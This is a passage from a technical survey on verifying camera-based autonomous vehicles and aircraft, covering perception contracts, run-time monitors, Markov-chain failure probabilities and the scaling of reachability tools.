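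The specification is strictest when the aircraft is near an edge and pointing outwards. When the aircraft is in the right third and pointing right, it must turn left at once. Three reports make the controller turn left: the correct one, "right third, pointing straight" and "middle third, pointing right". When the aircraft is in the middle third and pointing straight, all nine reports are safe. The model aircraft can reach seven combinations of position and heading, which gives 63 pairs of true state and report. The specification allows 39 of these pairs, whereas requiring perfect accuracy would allow only seven.

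Păsăreanu and colleagues also measured the network's errors on 11,108 images from their industrial partner. When the aircraft is in the right third and pointing right, their figures imply that the network gets both position and heading right only about 31% of the time, but about 74% of its reports are safe. This treats errors in position and heading as independent, as the paper's model does. The remaining 26% is still far too high, but the specification separates these unsafe reports from the harmless errors. The industrial partner uses the specifications to help write requirements for the network.

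The assumptions stay small when the model divides the taxiway more finely:

| Position bands | Possible reports | States in M₁ | States in the assumption | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 s |
| 15 | 45 | 2,151 | 43 | 0.14 s |
| 51 | 153 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 s |
| 101 | 303 | 92,709 | 301 | 81.5 s |

### A monitor that sees only the reports

A weakest assumption can also serve as a run-time monitor, a program that follows the network's reports and stops the vehicle when the assumption forbids one. Such a monitor can't check A_w, because A_w refers to the true state, which the vehicle relies on the network to estimate. The table therefore gives sizes for a second assumption, which refers only to reports. It is at least as restrictive as A_w, and for some systems no such assumption exists.

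It does exist for TaxiNet. The researchers added the monitor to their model and used PRISM, a program that checks probabilistic models, to confirm that the monitored aircraft never violates either requirement. They also calculated the probability that the monitor would have to step in, which approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for the more accurate of two networks. The paper's error rates imply that the coarsest monitor would stop about 8% of runs by the second report and about half by the tenth. Within the model, none of these stops is a false alarm, because each forbidden report would have sent the aircraft off the taxiway or turned it too far.

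The monitor does not need the true state because the model aircraft always starts in the middle, pointing straight, and its motion is completely predictable. Each report determines a command and each command determines the next position, so the monitor can work out where the aircraft is from the reports alone. Accordingly, the assumption in the table has exactly one state for each combination of position and heading that the aircraft can reach. This predictability also means that a network could satisfy the assumption by ignoring the camera and always reporting "middle, straight". The model aircraft would then keep rolling straight ahead forever, but a real one would drift.

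The number of tolerable errors depends on how much disturbance the engineer includes in the dynamics. Suppose that, on the narrow road, a gust can push the vehicle one position to either side after each move. If the vehicle is on the left and the report is "centre", it stays on the left and a gust can blow it off the road. If it is in the centre and the report is "left", it moves to the right, where a gust can also blow it off the road. Now only the three accurate pairs of position and report are safe. A monitor without access to the true position can't help, because after the first gust the vehicle could be in any of the three positions, and every report would be dangerous in at least one of them.

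A monitor also needs a safe way to intervene. An aircraft on a taxiway can brake, but one that is about to land cannot just stop. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) instead restricts which actions the controller can choose. Its safety bound depends on the assumption that the system never reaches certain "stuck" states.

### Perception contracts

Mitra's group works with continuous positions and speeds instead of a finite list of states. A perception contract assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of allowed reports. It must meet two conditions:

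- **Conformance:** for every state and environment in a given range, the network's report lies in M(x).
- **Correctness:** the system meets its requirement even if each report can be anything in M(x).

Together they imply that the real system is safe within that range. If the vehicle is in one of the computed reachable states, conformance guarantees that the next report is in M(x), and the reachability calculation already covers every move that such a report can cause. The range must include every state the real system can reach, but a very rough over-approximation of those states is enough to start with, so the argument isn't circular.

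Suppose a vehicle is x metres to the right of the centreline, must stay within 1.5 m of it, and at each step moves left by half the reported distance x̂. Its next position is x − 0.5x̂, which is safe exactly when

2x − 3 ≤ x̂ ≤ 2x + 3.

In the centre, any report from −3 to 3 m is safe. At the right-hand limit, the safe reports run from 0 to 6 m, so the network can overestimate the distance by 4.5 m but underestimate it by only 1.5 m. A single accuracy limit for the whole road would have to be 1.5 m.

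Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) introduced this kind of contract in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*. They fitted a simple formula to the network's typical output in each part of the state space, then made the allowed set around that output as large as safety permits. For example, if the network typically outputs 1 m when the vehicle is at the right-hand limit, the largest safe interval centred on that output runs from 0 to 2 m. They proved correctness with CBMC, a program that checks software code, for a lane-keeping car and a robot that drives between rows of corn. They then measured how often the real network stayed inside the contract, and found that the rate exceeded 90% in some conditions but was low in parts of the state space.

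### Narrowing the conditions until the proof succeeds

Hsieh and colleagues' method produces a safe contract, but the network may not fit it. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) starts with a contract that fits the network to a chosen degree, then looks for conditions in which that contract is safe.

They first run the network on sampled states and environments and fit a formula to its typical report. Around this they place a ball just large enough to contain a chosen share of the reports. To decide how many samples they need, they use Hoeffding's inequality, which says that with probability at least 1 − δ,

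true share ≥ measured share − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where n is the number of samples. To keep the gap to one percentage point with δ = 0.1%, they need about 34,500 samples, and they took 40,000. Strictly, the inequality applies to a contract chosen before sampling. Li and colleagues fit theirs to the same samples, so the true share may be slightly lower.

The DaRePC algorithm then computes the reachable states under the contract. If these all meet the requirement, it finishes. If at some moment they all lie outside the safe region, it returns the starting states and environments as a counterexample. If only some lie outside, it splits the set of starting states, removes environments in which perception is inaccurate, fits a new contract and repeats the check. The set of environments shrinks towards one nominal environment in which the system is known to work from at least one starting state.

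The researchers tested this on two simulated systems. In the first, an aircraft approaches a runway along a three-degree slope that begins 2.3 km from the touchdown point. A neural network finds marked points on the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation uses them to estimate the aircraft's position and heading. The aircraft must stay inside a series of shrinking boxes or abandon the landing. In the second, a drone flies through a series of gates and estimates its position by comparing camera images with a learned model of the room.

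| | Landing aircraft | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 6 | 12 |
| Conditions varied | ambient light, angle of the sun | fog, ambient light |
| Rounds of refinement | 12 | 23 |
| Sampled reports inside the contract | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Reports inside the contract during test runs | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Safe runs within the proved conditions | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Unsafe runs outside those conditions | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

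The proved conditions for the aircraft had an irregular shape. As expected, the algorithm removed most settings with very dim or very bright ambient light. It also removed some with nearly normal light and the sun at roughly 14 to 23 degrees to the runway, because glare hid the marked points. Perception worked well at the same sun angles in dimmer light, because the sun made up for the missing light. An engineer who tested each factor separately could have missed this combination.

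The algorithm returned a counterexample for a larger set of starting positions, with heights between 100 and 140 m instead of 118 and 122 m. All 30 simulations from the states and environments the algorithm identified violated the requirement.

### Correcting perception during a drive

A contract maps the true state to the possible reports, but a moving vehicle has only the report. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, therefore trained a small network to map each report to a region that should contain the true state. They used it to land a real quadcopter on a pad. If the region was too large to fit inside the permitted landing box, which was 10 cm wide and 5 cm high, the quadcopter moved closer and measured again. It landed once the region fit.

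The quadcopter landed safely in all ten trials, but in only one of ten when the same program trusted every measurement. The region did not contain the true position in 0.19% of tests at the camera delay used to train the network, and in 11.05% at the longest delay tested. The quadcopter found the pad with standard software that reads a printed marker, so the experiment was more about timing errors than errors by a perception network.

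Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, apply the idea to neural perception in a car. For a report y, they use the preimage of the contract,

M⁻¹(y) = all states x for which y lies in M(x).

Their program picks the riskiest of these states and passes it to the controller in place of the network's report. For example, if the network reports a car 40 m ahead but the true distance could be 25 to 45 m, the controller acts as if it were 25 m. Miao and colleagues prove that this keeps the vehicle safe under three conditions. The controller must be safe with perfect perception, any action that is safe in a riskier state must also be safe in a less risky one, and the set of possible states must always contain the true one.

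They tested the method in CARLA on a car that follows another car and keeps to its lane. One neural network detects the car ahead and a second finds the lane markings. Three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers gave 54 scenarios, all of which were safe when the controller received the true state. When it relied on the networks instead, only the nine scenarios in clear weather were safe. The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios (73%) safe, and the car took only 2.8% longer on average in the corrected scenarios.

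In the other 12 failures, the true state had fallen outside the computed set. The set was learned from about 5,000 recorded examples instead of being derived from a proved contract, and it contained the true state for 91.2% of test data. The choice of controller seems to matter as well. Nine of the 12 failures occurred with one of the three controllers and none with another, although all three used the same perception networks and the same correction.

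### A proof on one side and samples on the other

The assume-guarantee rule needs both of its premises to hold. Păsăreanu and colleagues, like Mitra's group, prove the premise about the controller and the dynamics, but they have only measurements to support the other premise, that the network satisfies the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues call a formal check of that premise infeasible, and Hsieh and colleagues say they will not attempt one. Such a check would require bounding the network's output for every image the camera could take in each state, which is the problem that perception surrogates were meant to avoid.

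In the landing study, the theorem requires every report to lie inside the contract. In the 30 test runs, about 410 of 30,000 reports lay outside it, an average of 14 per run. All 30 runs were safe and only one left the computed reachable set, but the theorem doesn't apply to any run that contained a report outside the contract. Those runs may have been safe because later reports corrected the earlier errors, or because the contract was stricter than necessary. The contract is only one of many sets that would keep the system safe, so a report outside it isn't always dangerous. The weakest assumption rules out only the reports that would make the system unsafe, but it is exact only for a simplified model of the vehicle.

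Measured conformance also depends on where the samples come from. Li and colleagues say their results make sense only if the conditions in use follow the same distribution as the samples. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, note that perception contracts offer no guarantee once the visual conditions change, and propose a guarantee that weakens as the new conditions depart from the old. Still, a contract states the assumption about perception explicitly, which published safety guarantees often fail to do, according to *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025).

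Even a perfect check of the network would show only whether it meets its contract, so Watson and colleagues object that a violated contract gives no measure of the danger. Suppose two networks steer the vehicle on the narrow road. When the vehicle is on the right, one network wrongly reports "left" once in a million frames and the other once in ten. Both violate the weakest assumption and therefore fail the check, although the second is far more dangerous. The specification is still useful because it identifies which errors to count, and an engineer can combine their frequencies with the model of the vehicle to calculate a probability of failure. Păsăreanu and colleagues used much the same method to calculate how often their monitor would stop the aircraft.

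## Computing the probability of failure from measured perception errors

Any large perception network will make some dangerous errors, so engineers need to know how often those errors would make the whole system fail. If the narrow-road network errs once in a million frames, it has a 0.1% chance of sending the vehicle off the road over 1,000 frames with the vehicle on the right. If it errs once in ten frames, it is almost certain to send the vehicle off the road in that time.

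Engineers can do a similar calculation for a complete control loop. They run the network on labelled images, tabulate how often it reports each position for each true position, and combine the table with a model of the controller and the vehicle to compute the probability of failure. They don't need to bound the network's output or model the camera, because the table already includes the effects of both the network and the camera. The size of the table doesn't depend on the number of parameters in the network. Even if the network is imperfect, engineers can compare the resulting probability with a limit or with that of another design.

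### From error counts to a Markov chain

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues computed the probability of failure for TaxiNet from measured perception errors in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023). They divided the taxiway into five bands, each 3.2 m wide, and used the same three headings, failure limits (8 m and 35°) and 11,108 images as in their work on weakest assumptions. The true and reported headings compared as follows:

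| True heading | Reported left | Reported straight | Reported right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,010 | 91 | 0 | 2,101 |
| Straight | 2,139 | 4,748 | 148 | 7,035 |
| Right | 211 | 744 | 1,017 | 1,972 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives the probability of each report. When the aircraft points straight, for example, the network reports "straight" with probability 4,748 / 7,035 = 0.675. In general, if C(s, y) is the number of images from state s for which the network reported y, then

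α(s, y) = C(s, y) / (the sum of C(s, y′) over all reports y′).

The table of these values is a probabilistic abstraction, and it replaces both the camera and the network. The controller g and the dynamics f are known, so the probability of moving from state s to state s′ in one step is

P(s, s′) = the sum of α(s, y) over all reports y for which f(s, g(y)) = s′.

The result is a Markov chain, a system whose next state depends only on its present state and chance.

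Suppose the aircraft is in the centre band and points straight. The network reports the correct band with probability 0.842 and the correct heading with probability 0.675. The model treats errors in position and heading as independent, so both reports are correct with probability 0.842 × 0.675 = 0.57. Some wrong reports also make the controller go straight, which brings the probability of going straight to 0.61. The aircraft turns left with probability 0.12. It turns right with probability 0.27, mostly because the network reports that it points left.

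After a right turn, the aircraft is one band to the right and points right. The controller then corrects the heading with probability 0.76, goes straight with probability 0.20, and turns further right, past the 35° limit, with probability 0.04. The aircraft therefore has about a 1% chance (0.27 × 0.04) of turning too far within two steps.

A model checker such as PRISM repeats this calculation for every state at every step and adds up the probability of reaching the failure state. For 30 steps, this took less than 0.1 seconds on a laptop.

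The calculation also gives credit for harmless or helpful errors. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, give the example of a car that must stop beside a pedestrian. At each step, its classifier reports "pedestrian" with probability 10/15, "other object" with probability 2/15 and "empty" with probability 3/15. Starting at top speed, the car must slow down at each of ten steps to stop in the right place. Either "pedestrian" or "other object" slows it down, so only the last report has to be correct. The car stops where it should with probability (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or about 0.089. (The paper prints 0.895, with the decimal point one place out.)

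### Separate tables for bright and dark images

A single table for all conditions can hide large differences between them. Watson and colleagues therefore made separate tables for the bright and dark TaxiNet images. Heading accuracy was 91.25% on the bright images and 53.87% on the dark ones. When the aircraft was in the centre band and pointing straight, the network classified both position and heading correctly for 964 bright images and output "centre, pointing left" for 44. For dark images, the counts were 499 and 621, so this wrong output was more common than the correct one.

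The researchers built a Markov chain for each lighting condition and analysed stretches of 20 steps. They considered three kinds of start:

- **Nominal:** the aircraft is in the centre band and points straight with a probability of at least 0.9.
- **Central:** it is in one of the three middle bands, at any heading, with a probability of at least 0.9.
- **Far right:** it is in the rightmost band with a probability of at least 0.9.

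The remaining probability, up to 0.1, can belong to any state, and the calculation puts it where it does the most harm. The worst-case probabilities of failure over two stretches are:

| Light in the two stretches | Nominal start | Central start | Far-right start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 0.030 | 0.099 | 0.215 |
| Bright, dark | 0.323 | 0.371 | 0.452 |
| Dark, bright | 0.368 | 0.570 | 0.455 |
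| Dark, dark | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.613 |
| Pooled | 0.307 | 0.462 | 0.399 |

In the pooled case, each step is bright or dark at random, in proportion to the numbers of bright and dark images. From a nominal start, the pooled figure of 0.307 is ten times the figure for an aircraft that taxis only in bright light, and little more than half the figure for one that taxis only in the dark. Darkness in the first stretch is worse than darkness in the second, probably because a bright first stretch lets the aircraft recover from a bad start.

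### A race car on different tracks

Watson and colleagues also analysed a simulated model racing car from the F1Tenth competition. Its network uses 21 lidar distances to estimate the car's heading and its position on a grid. Straights, left turns and right turns each have their own table. The car fails if it hits a wall or doesn't finish a segment within 30 steps. Its controller completes every segment if perception is perfect and the car starts facing straight ahead.

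| Track | Nominal start | Start to the right |
|---|---|---|
| Four straights | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Right, straight, straight, right | 0.060 | 0.203 |
| Four right turns | 0.069 | 0.213 |
| Four left turns | 0.338 | 0.804 |
| Right, straight, straight, left | 0.514 | 0.513 |

These results suggest that the car may be acceptable on a clockwise loop but needs more work before it drives an anticlockwise one. From a nominal start, one left turn at the end of a mixed track is more dangerous than four left turns in a row. This is probably because earlier segments affect where the car enters the turn. If so, adding up a separate failure rate for each segment would give the wrong answer.

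### Combining stretches

To avoid analysing every sequence from the beginning, Watson and colleagues compute a summary of each kind of stretch. It consists of a list b, the probability of failing from each starting state, and a table A, the probability of ending in each working state without having failed. For one stretch followed by another, the combined summary is

A = A₁A₂ and b = b₁ + A₁b₂.

The second formula adds the probability of failing in the first stretch to the probability of surviving the first and failing in the second. If x lists the probabilities of the starting states, the total probability of failure is x · b. An engineer who sets a maximum acceptable probability ε can also use this to find the permitted starts, which are those with x · b ≤ ε.

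Computing the summaries took 80 seconds for TaxiNet and 361 seconds for the race car, on a single laptop processor. Finding all the worst cases for both systems then took less than 0.2 seconds. PRISM took 482 seconds to analyse 64 bright stretches as one long system.

Often nobody knows in advance how many stretches there will be. For this case, the researchers have a rule that needs only a condition on the starting probabilities that still holds after each stretch. They illustrate it with a system that has two working states:

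| Starting state | Ends in state 1 | Ends in state 2 | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| State 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Let x₁ and x₂ be the probabilities of starting in each state, and suppose that neither is more than 0.7. The probability of failure is 0.2x₁ + 0.1x₂. It is highest when x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.3, which gives 0.14 + 0.03 = 0.17. (The paper prints 0.15, which this arithmetic doesn't support.)

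If the system survives, the new probability of being in state 1 is

x₁′ = (0.6x₁ + 0.2x₂) / (1 − 0.2x₁ − 0.1x₂).

The division is necessary because runs that failed no longer count. As x₁ goes from 0.3 to 0.7, x₁′ goes from 0.37 to 0.58. Neither state therefore has a probability above 0.7 at the start of the next stretch, and the limit of 0.17 applies again. The system survives each stretch with a probability of at least 0.83, so over k stretches it fails with a probability of at most

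1 − 0.83ᵏ.

For ten stretches, the bound is 0.84. Following the probabilities exactly from x₁ = 0.7 gives 0.80, so the rule loses some precision.

The rule also covers different kinds of stretches in any order, provided that every kind preserves the condition and has the same limit on failure. To find a condition, the researchers choose a limit ε and include every start from which each kind of stretch fails with probability at most ε. A solver checks whether runs that survive a stretch still meet this condition at its end. If some don't, the researchers try a higher ε.

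For TaxiNet in any mixture of light and dark, the limit is 0.306 per stretch, so the bound reaches 0.67 after three stretches. In bright light alone, a limit of 0.01 holds for suitable starting states, and the bound is still below 0.1 after ten stretches. The race car's limit is 0.74 if the track can include left turns, 0.13 if it has only straights and right turns, and zero if it has only straights, however long the track is.

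### Too few images and too coarse a grid

Watson and colleagues say their error probabilities "should be taken with a grain of salt" because the models are highly simplified. For instance, the centre band of the taxiway extends 1.6 m to each side, so the model cannot represent Boeing's 1.5 m limit. The model also assumes that the network makes the same errors everywhere within a band.

The error probabilities estimated from these counts are uncertain. In the heading table, the network never reported "right" when the aircraft pointed left, so the Markov chain gives this error a probability of zero. But an error with a true probability of 0.14% would be absent from 2,101 images about one time in twenty. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the probability of failure to allow for limited data, but they left out errors that never occurred in the images. They could calculate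 these intervals for no more than four steps within a two-hour time limit.

*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu et al., 2025) tested what happens when engineers ignore both problems. In the CARLA driving simulator, a car with an emergency braking system approached a stopped car, which the system detected with a neural network. The researchers measured detection rates at different distances in 181,000 images from 500 approaches at a constant speed. They then let the system brake in 500 further runs, starting 50 m away at 20 m/s, and the car crashed in 330. Models that used a single estimated detection rate for each range of distances never produced a result that included the true probability of safety, however narrow the ranges.

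Their own method replaces each rate with an interval. It starts with a confidence interval for the average rate within a distance range, then widens it to allow for changes in the rate across that range. In a synthetic test, the detection rate falls from 62% at 30 m to 38% at 40 m, so the interval for that range grows by 24 percentage points in each direction. Narrower ranges need less widening, but each contains fewer images, which makes the confidence interval wider.

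With these intervals, the model checker returns a range of probabilities instead of one number. This range contained the measured probability of safety in every test, but it became wide when the distance ranges were large. The guarantee holds only if the fitted curve shows at least as much change within each distance range as really occurs. It also relies on confidence intervals that assume the images are independent, but each approach supplied about 360 images of the same red car.

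Peper and colleagues also use intervals, and then estimate the probability that the intervals fit a new environment. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses measured errors to set high-confidence, state-dependent bounds on the perception error. It then applies reachability analysis to the bounded errors, without using a Markov chain.

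### When one error makes the next more likely

The Markov chains for TaxiNet and the race car draw a new report at every step, using only the true state and the environment condition, so an error in one frame has no direct effect on the chance of an error in the next. But whatever causes an error in one image is often present in the next. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) describes a lidar detector that missed a car for three frames and then detected it again. If a tracker initially gave a 99.9% probability that the car was present, and treated misses as independent with a 5% chance each, that probability would fall to 11% after the third miss. If the tracker allowed for misses that persist, the probability would still be 87.5%.

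Correlated errors can make a system either safer or more dangerous than the Markov chain predicts, depending on how many errors it takes to cause a failure. Suppose a network is wrong in 5% of frames and the vehicle has ten frames to act. The errors could range from independent to fully correlated, where the network is wrong in all ten frames or in none.

| What causes a failure | Independent errors | All ten frames or none |
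|---|---|---|
| A single error | 40% | 5% |
| Ten errors in a row | one in ten trillion | 5% |

The car that must slow down at every step is close to the first case. If its classifier gave the same label all ten times, the car would stop in the right place with probability 10/15, or 0.67, instead of 0.089. A vehicle that can recover from a brief error is closer to the second case. In car-following simulations, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that the length of the gaps in detection affected collisions much more than the overall detection rate did. Raising the detection rate beyond about 75% did not prevent any more collisions. For such a vehicle, a model that assumes independent errors can make the system look much safer than it is.

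The same independence assumption affects safeguards that take another image after rejecting one. Păsăreanu and colleagues added a check that rejects an image if the values of certain neurons suggest a large error. About 82% of images passed, and heading accuracy among those was 76%, compared with 70% overall. In their model, the aircraft takes another image after each rejection and gives up after ten. If images were independent, the probability of ten rejections in a row would be 0.179¹⁰, or about three in a hundred million. But on a dark taxiway, the next image may well fail the check for the same reason as the last.

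Using separate tables for bright and dark images accounts for lighting, a cause of error that can persist from step to step. The published accuracy figures imply that about 57% of the TaxiNet images were dark. If the light stays the same throughout a run, the probability of failure from a central start is at most 0.43 × 0.099 + 0.57 × 0.694 = 0.44. The pooled model, which redraws the light at every step, gives 0.462, so in this case ignoring the correlation in lighting between steps makes the system look slightly more dangerous than it is.

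Other causes can remain within each table. Salay and colleagues consider a car waiting to turn left that misjudges the position of oncoming traffic. They say that engineers can treat errors caused by rain or snow as independent between frames, but not errors caused by the reflective surface of an oncoming car, because that surface is still there in the next frame. They therefore use a different formula for each condition to compute the probability of a dangerous sequence from the single-frame error rate.

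Another remedy is to include the cause in the state. Motro and Ghosh give each tracked object a hidden yes-or-no variable that records whether the detector can currently see it and changes randomly over time. A Markov chain for a control loop could include one such variable, but this would double the number of states, and engineers would need recorded sequences instead of separate images to measure how long the detector stays unable to see an object.

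## How far each method scales

Adding one yes-or-no variable to a Markov chain doubles the number of states, and adding one with 100 values multiplies it by 100. If a program divides each state variable into 100 intervals, two variables give 100² = 10,000 cells. Twelve variables, the number in a standard model of a quadcopter, give 10²⁴ cells. A computer that checked a million cells a second would need about 32 billion years to check them all.

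A verification problem can also grow through more neurons in the network, more time steps, larger camera images, or more varied surroundings. A method's success at scaling in one respect is a poor predictor of its success in another. For example, the emergency-braking proofs included an image network, but the state had only two variables, and the complete result still took 1,043 GPU-hours.

### The 2026 competition on neural controllers

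The ARCH competition runs reachability tools on the same benchmarks and hardware. Sasaki and colleagues report that the 2026 competition had four tools and 12 benchmarks. All the controllers took numerical state values as input. The networks had at most about a thousand neurons, five hidden layers, 12 inputs and nine outputs. Other tools can analyse larger networks in isolation from the systems that use them.

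The table gives times in seconds for three of the tools. A plain number means the tool proved the requirement, and "fails" means the tool found a run that violates it.

| Benchmark | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, first controller | 4 | unknown | 67 | 825 |
| Double pendulum, second controller | 4 | fails, 5.6 | fails, 1.2 | fails, 0.4 |
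| Cart with a rotating weight, stay in bounds | 4 | 9.0 | 2.9 | 66 |
| Car driving to a goal | 4 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 412 | 135 | no proof |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | 4 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | unknown | no result | unknown |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 227, smaller starting set | unknown | no result |
| Cruise control | 6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
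| Rotating rigid body | 6 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Airplane | 12 | fails, 6.8 | fails, 6.1 | fails, 1.9 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 | 3,466 | unknown |

All three tools also proved, in about seven seconds or less, that the cart reaches a goal under two other controllers. The remaining benchmark is an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and the tools gave the same result on every case that more than one of them was run on. The fourth tool, immrax, returned six results, the slowest in 33 seconds. It models the network as updating its command continuously instead of at fixed intervals. Under this model the single pendulum violates its requirement, although the other three tools proved that it meets the requirement with the sampled controller.

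*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the results of five tools on the same 12 benchmarks as the year before. The verdicts were essentially the same, and the main change was in speed. After its developers rewrote part of its code, JuliaReach took 14 minutes instead of 40 for the double pendulum and 66 seconds instead of 232 for the cart.

The number of state variables doesn't explain the times in the table. JuliaReach took over 100 times as long on the double pendulum as on the rotating body, which has two more variables. The airplane has 12 variables, but one failing run was enough to disprove the property being checked. Training also made a large difference. The two obstacle-avoiding robots have networks of identical size, but CORA took 412 seconds on one and 2.3 seconds on the other, whose network was trained on sets of states instead of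 single points. An engineer may therefore gain more from choosing how to train a controller than from waiting for a faster tool.

### One quadrotor, three outcomes

In the quadrotor benchmark, a drone must climb to between 0.94 and 1.06 m and be holding that height at the end of five seconds. Its controller has three hidden layers of 64 neurons. The three position coordinates and three velocities each start anywhere from −0.4 to 0.4, and the other six variables start at zero.

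CORA proved the requirement in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach split four of the six uncertain variables, which divided the starting set into 8 × 8 × 8 × 2 = 1,024 pieces, and took 3,466 seconds, almost an hour. Splitting all six variables into eight parts each would have made 262,144 pieces and taken about ten days at the same rate.

JuliaReach could not prove the requirement for the full starting set. It succeeded in about ten seconds when each of the six variables ranged from −0.004 to 0.004. This smaller set is 100 times narrower in each variable, so it has a trillionth (1/100⁶) of the original's volume. Verifying enough sets of that size to cover the original, at ten seconds each, would take about 300,000 years of computing.

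The problem had the same 12 variables for all three tools, so the differences in their results come from their methods. But CORA's success did not extend to a version of the quadrotor that moves in discrete time steps. In a comparison by Akinwande and colleagues, no tool could verify that version, including CORA and their own program, CLIPPER.

### Four variables can be enough to defeat a tool

Spacecraft docking is hard to verify even though it has only four state variables and simple equations of motion. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the speed limit, which depends on the distance to the other spacecraft through squares and square roots. A tool has to track which speeds occur at which distances. If it bounds speed and distance separately, the resulting box includes the highest speed at the shortest distance, which may break the limit even if no run does.

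The margin between the speed and the limit also matters. JuliaReach proved the requirement in seven seconds after the range of starting speeds was halved. This widens the margin at the worst corner of the starting set from 0.7 cm/s to about 20 cm/s, which leaves much more room for loose bounds. The margin can't be the whole explanation, though, because CORA's reachable set grows out of control, and computing that set doesn't involve the limit.

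The cart-pole, a pole balanced on a moving cart, is hard to verify because it takes so many steps. Its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, and the requirement covers the period from 8 to 10 seconds, which is steps 400 to 500. The quadrotor's controller acts only 50 times. If the approximations in each step make the computed set 1% wider, the set is 1.6 times as wide after 50 steps and 145 times as wide after 500. The cart-pole requirement allows little widening, because the position, angle and angular speed must all end within 0.001 of zero. CORA proved it only for a smaller starting set, with the range of each of the four variables cut to 40%, which leaves 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, of the original set.

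### Seventy-two variables

A tool that doesn't divide the state space into cells avoids the rapid growth in their number as variables are added. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) describes each set by a centre, an error interval and a table of how each variable depends on the variables' starting values. The table has about n² entries for n variables, so going from 12 variables to 72 takes about 36 times the memory, whereas dividing the state space would take 10¹²⁰ times as many cells. On a graphics processor, the program computed guaranteed reachable sets for one quadrotor in 0.14 seconds and for a swarm of six, with 72 variables, in 0.20 seconds. In the position coordinates, the swarm's sets were on average 1.37 times as wide as the region that 100,000 simulated runs covered.

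However, the swarm's starting positions and velocities varied by only 0.05 in each direction, against 0.4 in the competition, and the analysis covered two seconds instead of five. In tests on a single quadrotor with runs up to five times longer, 42% of the continuous-time calculations failed, ending with sets of infinite size. Splitting the starting sets along three angles reduced the failure rate to 24%.

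Splitting makes the number of dimensions a problem again. The swarm has 36 uncertain starting values, and cutting each range in half once would produce 2³⁶ pieces, or about 69 billion. Shen and Chou split only the variables that matter most, which works if there are few of them. On a robot arm with ten joints and 40 state variables, the computed range of the hand was still about one and a half times as wide as the range found by sampling, even with 512 pieces.

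### Larger images and more varied scenes

With a perception surrogate, the number of inputs to the proof no longer depends on the number of pixels, but the program must still bound every neuron that generates or processes the image. Images in the braking benchmark have 1,024 pixels (32 × 32), while a 1000 × 600 image has nearly 600 times as many.

Varying the surroundings adds cases much as extra state variables do, because each latent is another input. Dividing the sun, the fog, and the stopped car's colour and angle into ten intervals each would multiply the number of cases to check by 10,000. The colour version of the braking proof varies only the sun. In the problems tried so far, an image network with two state variables and one latent is already close to the limit.

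### How many simulations a claim needs

A larger network or a longer run makes each simulation slower, but neither affects how many simulations an engineer needs to support a given claim. Suppose each run fails with probability p. The probability that n independent runs all succeed is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn),

which is about 5% when pn = 3. So if all n runs succeed, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. The number of state variables doesn't appear in this formula. Nor does the variety of the scenes, as long as the runs come from the distribution that the claim is about.

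Simulation requires more runs when failures are rarer. After 4,000 runs without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.075%. Showing that the system fails at most once in a billion runs takes about three billion runs without a failure, according to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026). At 30 seconds each, the length of the TaxiNet runs, that is over 2,800 years of simulated taxiing.

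The formula also requires every run to be an independent draw from the same distribution. A guided search breaks this condition because it uses earlier results to choose the next run. If it finds no failure in 1,000 runs, but 900 of them covered only one tenth of the situations, the other nine tenths had just 100 runs. The failure rate there could still be 3%, whereas 1,000 random runs without a failure would have put an upper bound of 0.3% on the overall rate.

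Importance sampling estimates how often failures would occur under the original distribution by weighting each run. If the search picks a situation ten times as often as that distribution would, a failure there counts for one tenth. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that such estimates are right on average, but that it is hard to know how far to trust one from few simulations. The paper proposes an estimator with a guarantee for a finite number of runs.

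### What guided search finds

Giving up the bound can be worthwhile if the search finds failures that random runs miss. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) compared eight falsification tools with random testing. Each tool had ten attempts at each requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. The systems included an automatic gearbox, a pacemaker and some neural controllers, but none had a camera.

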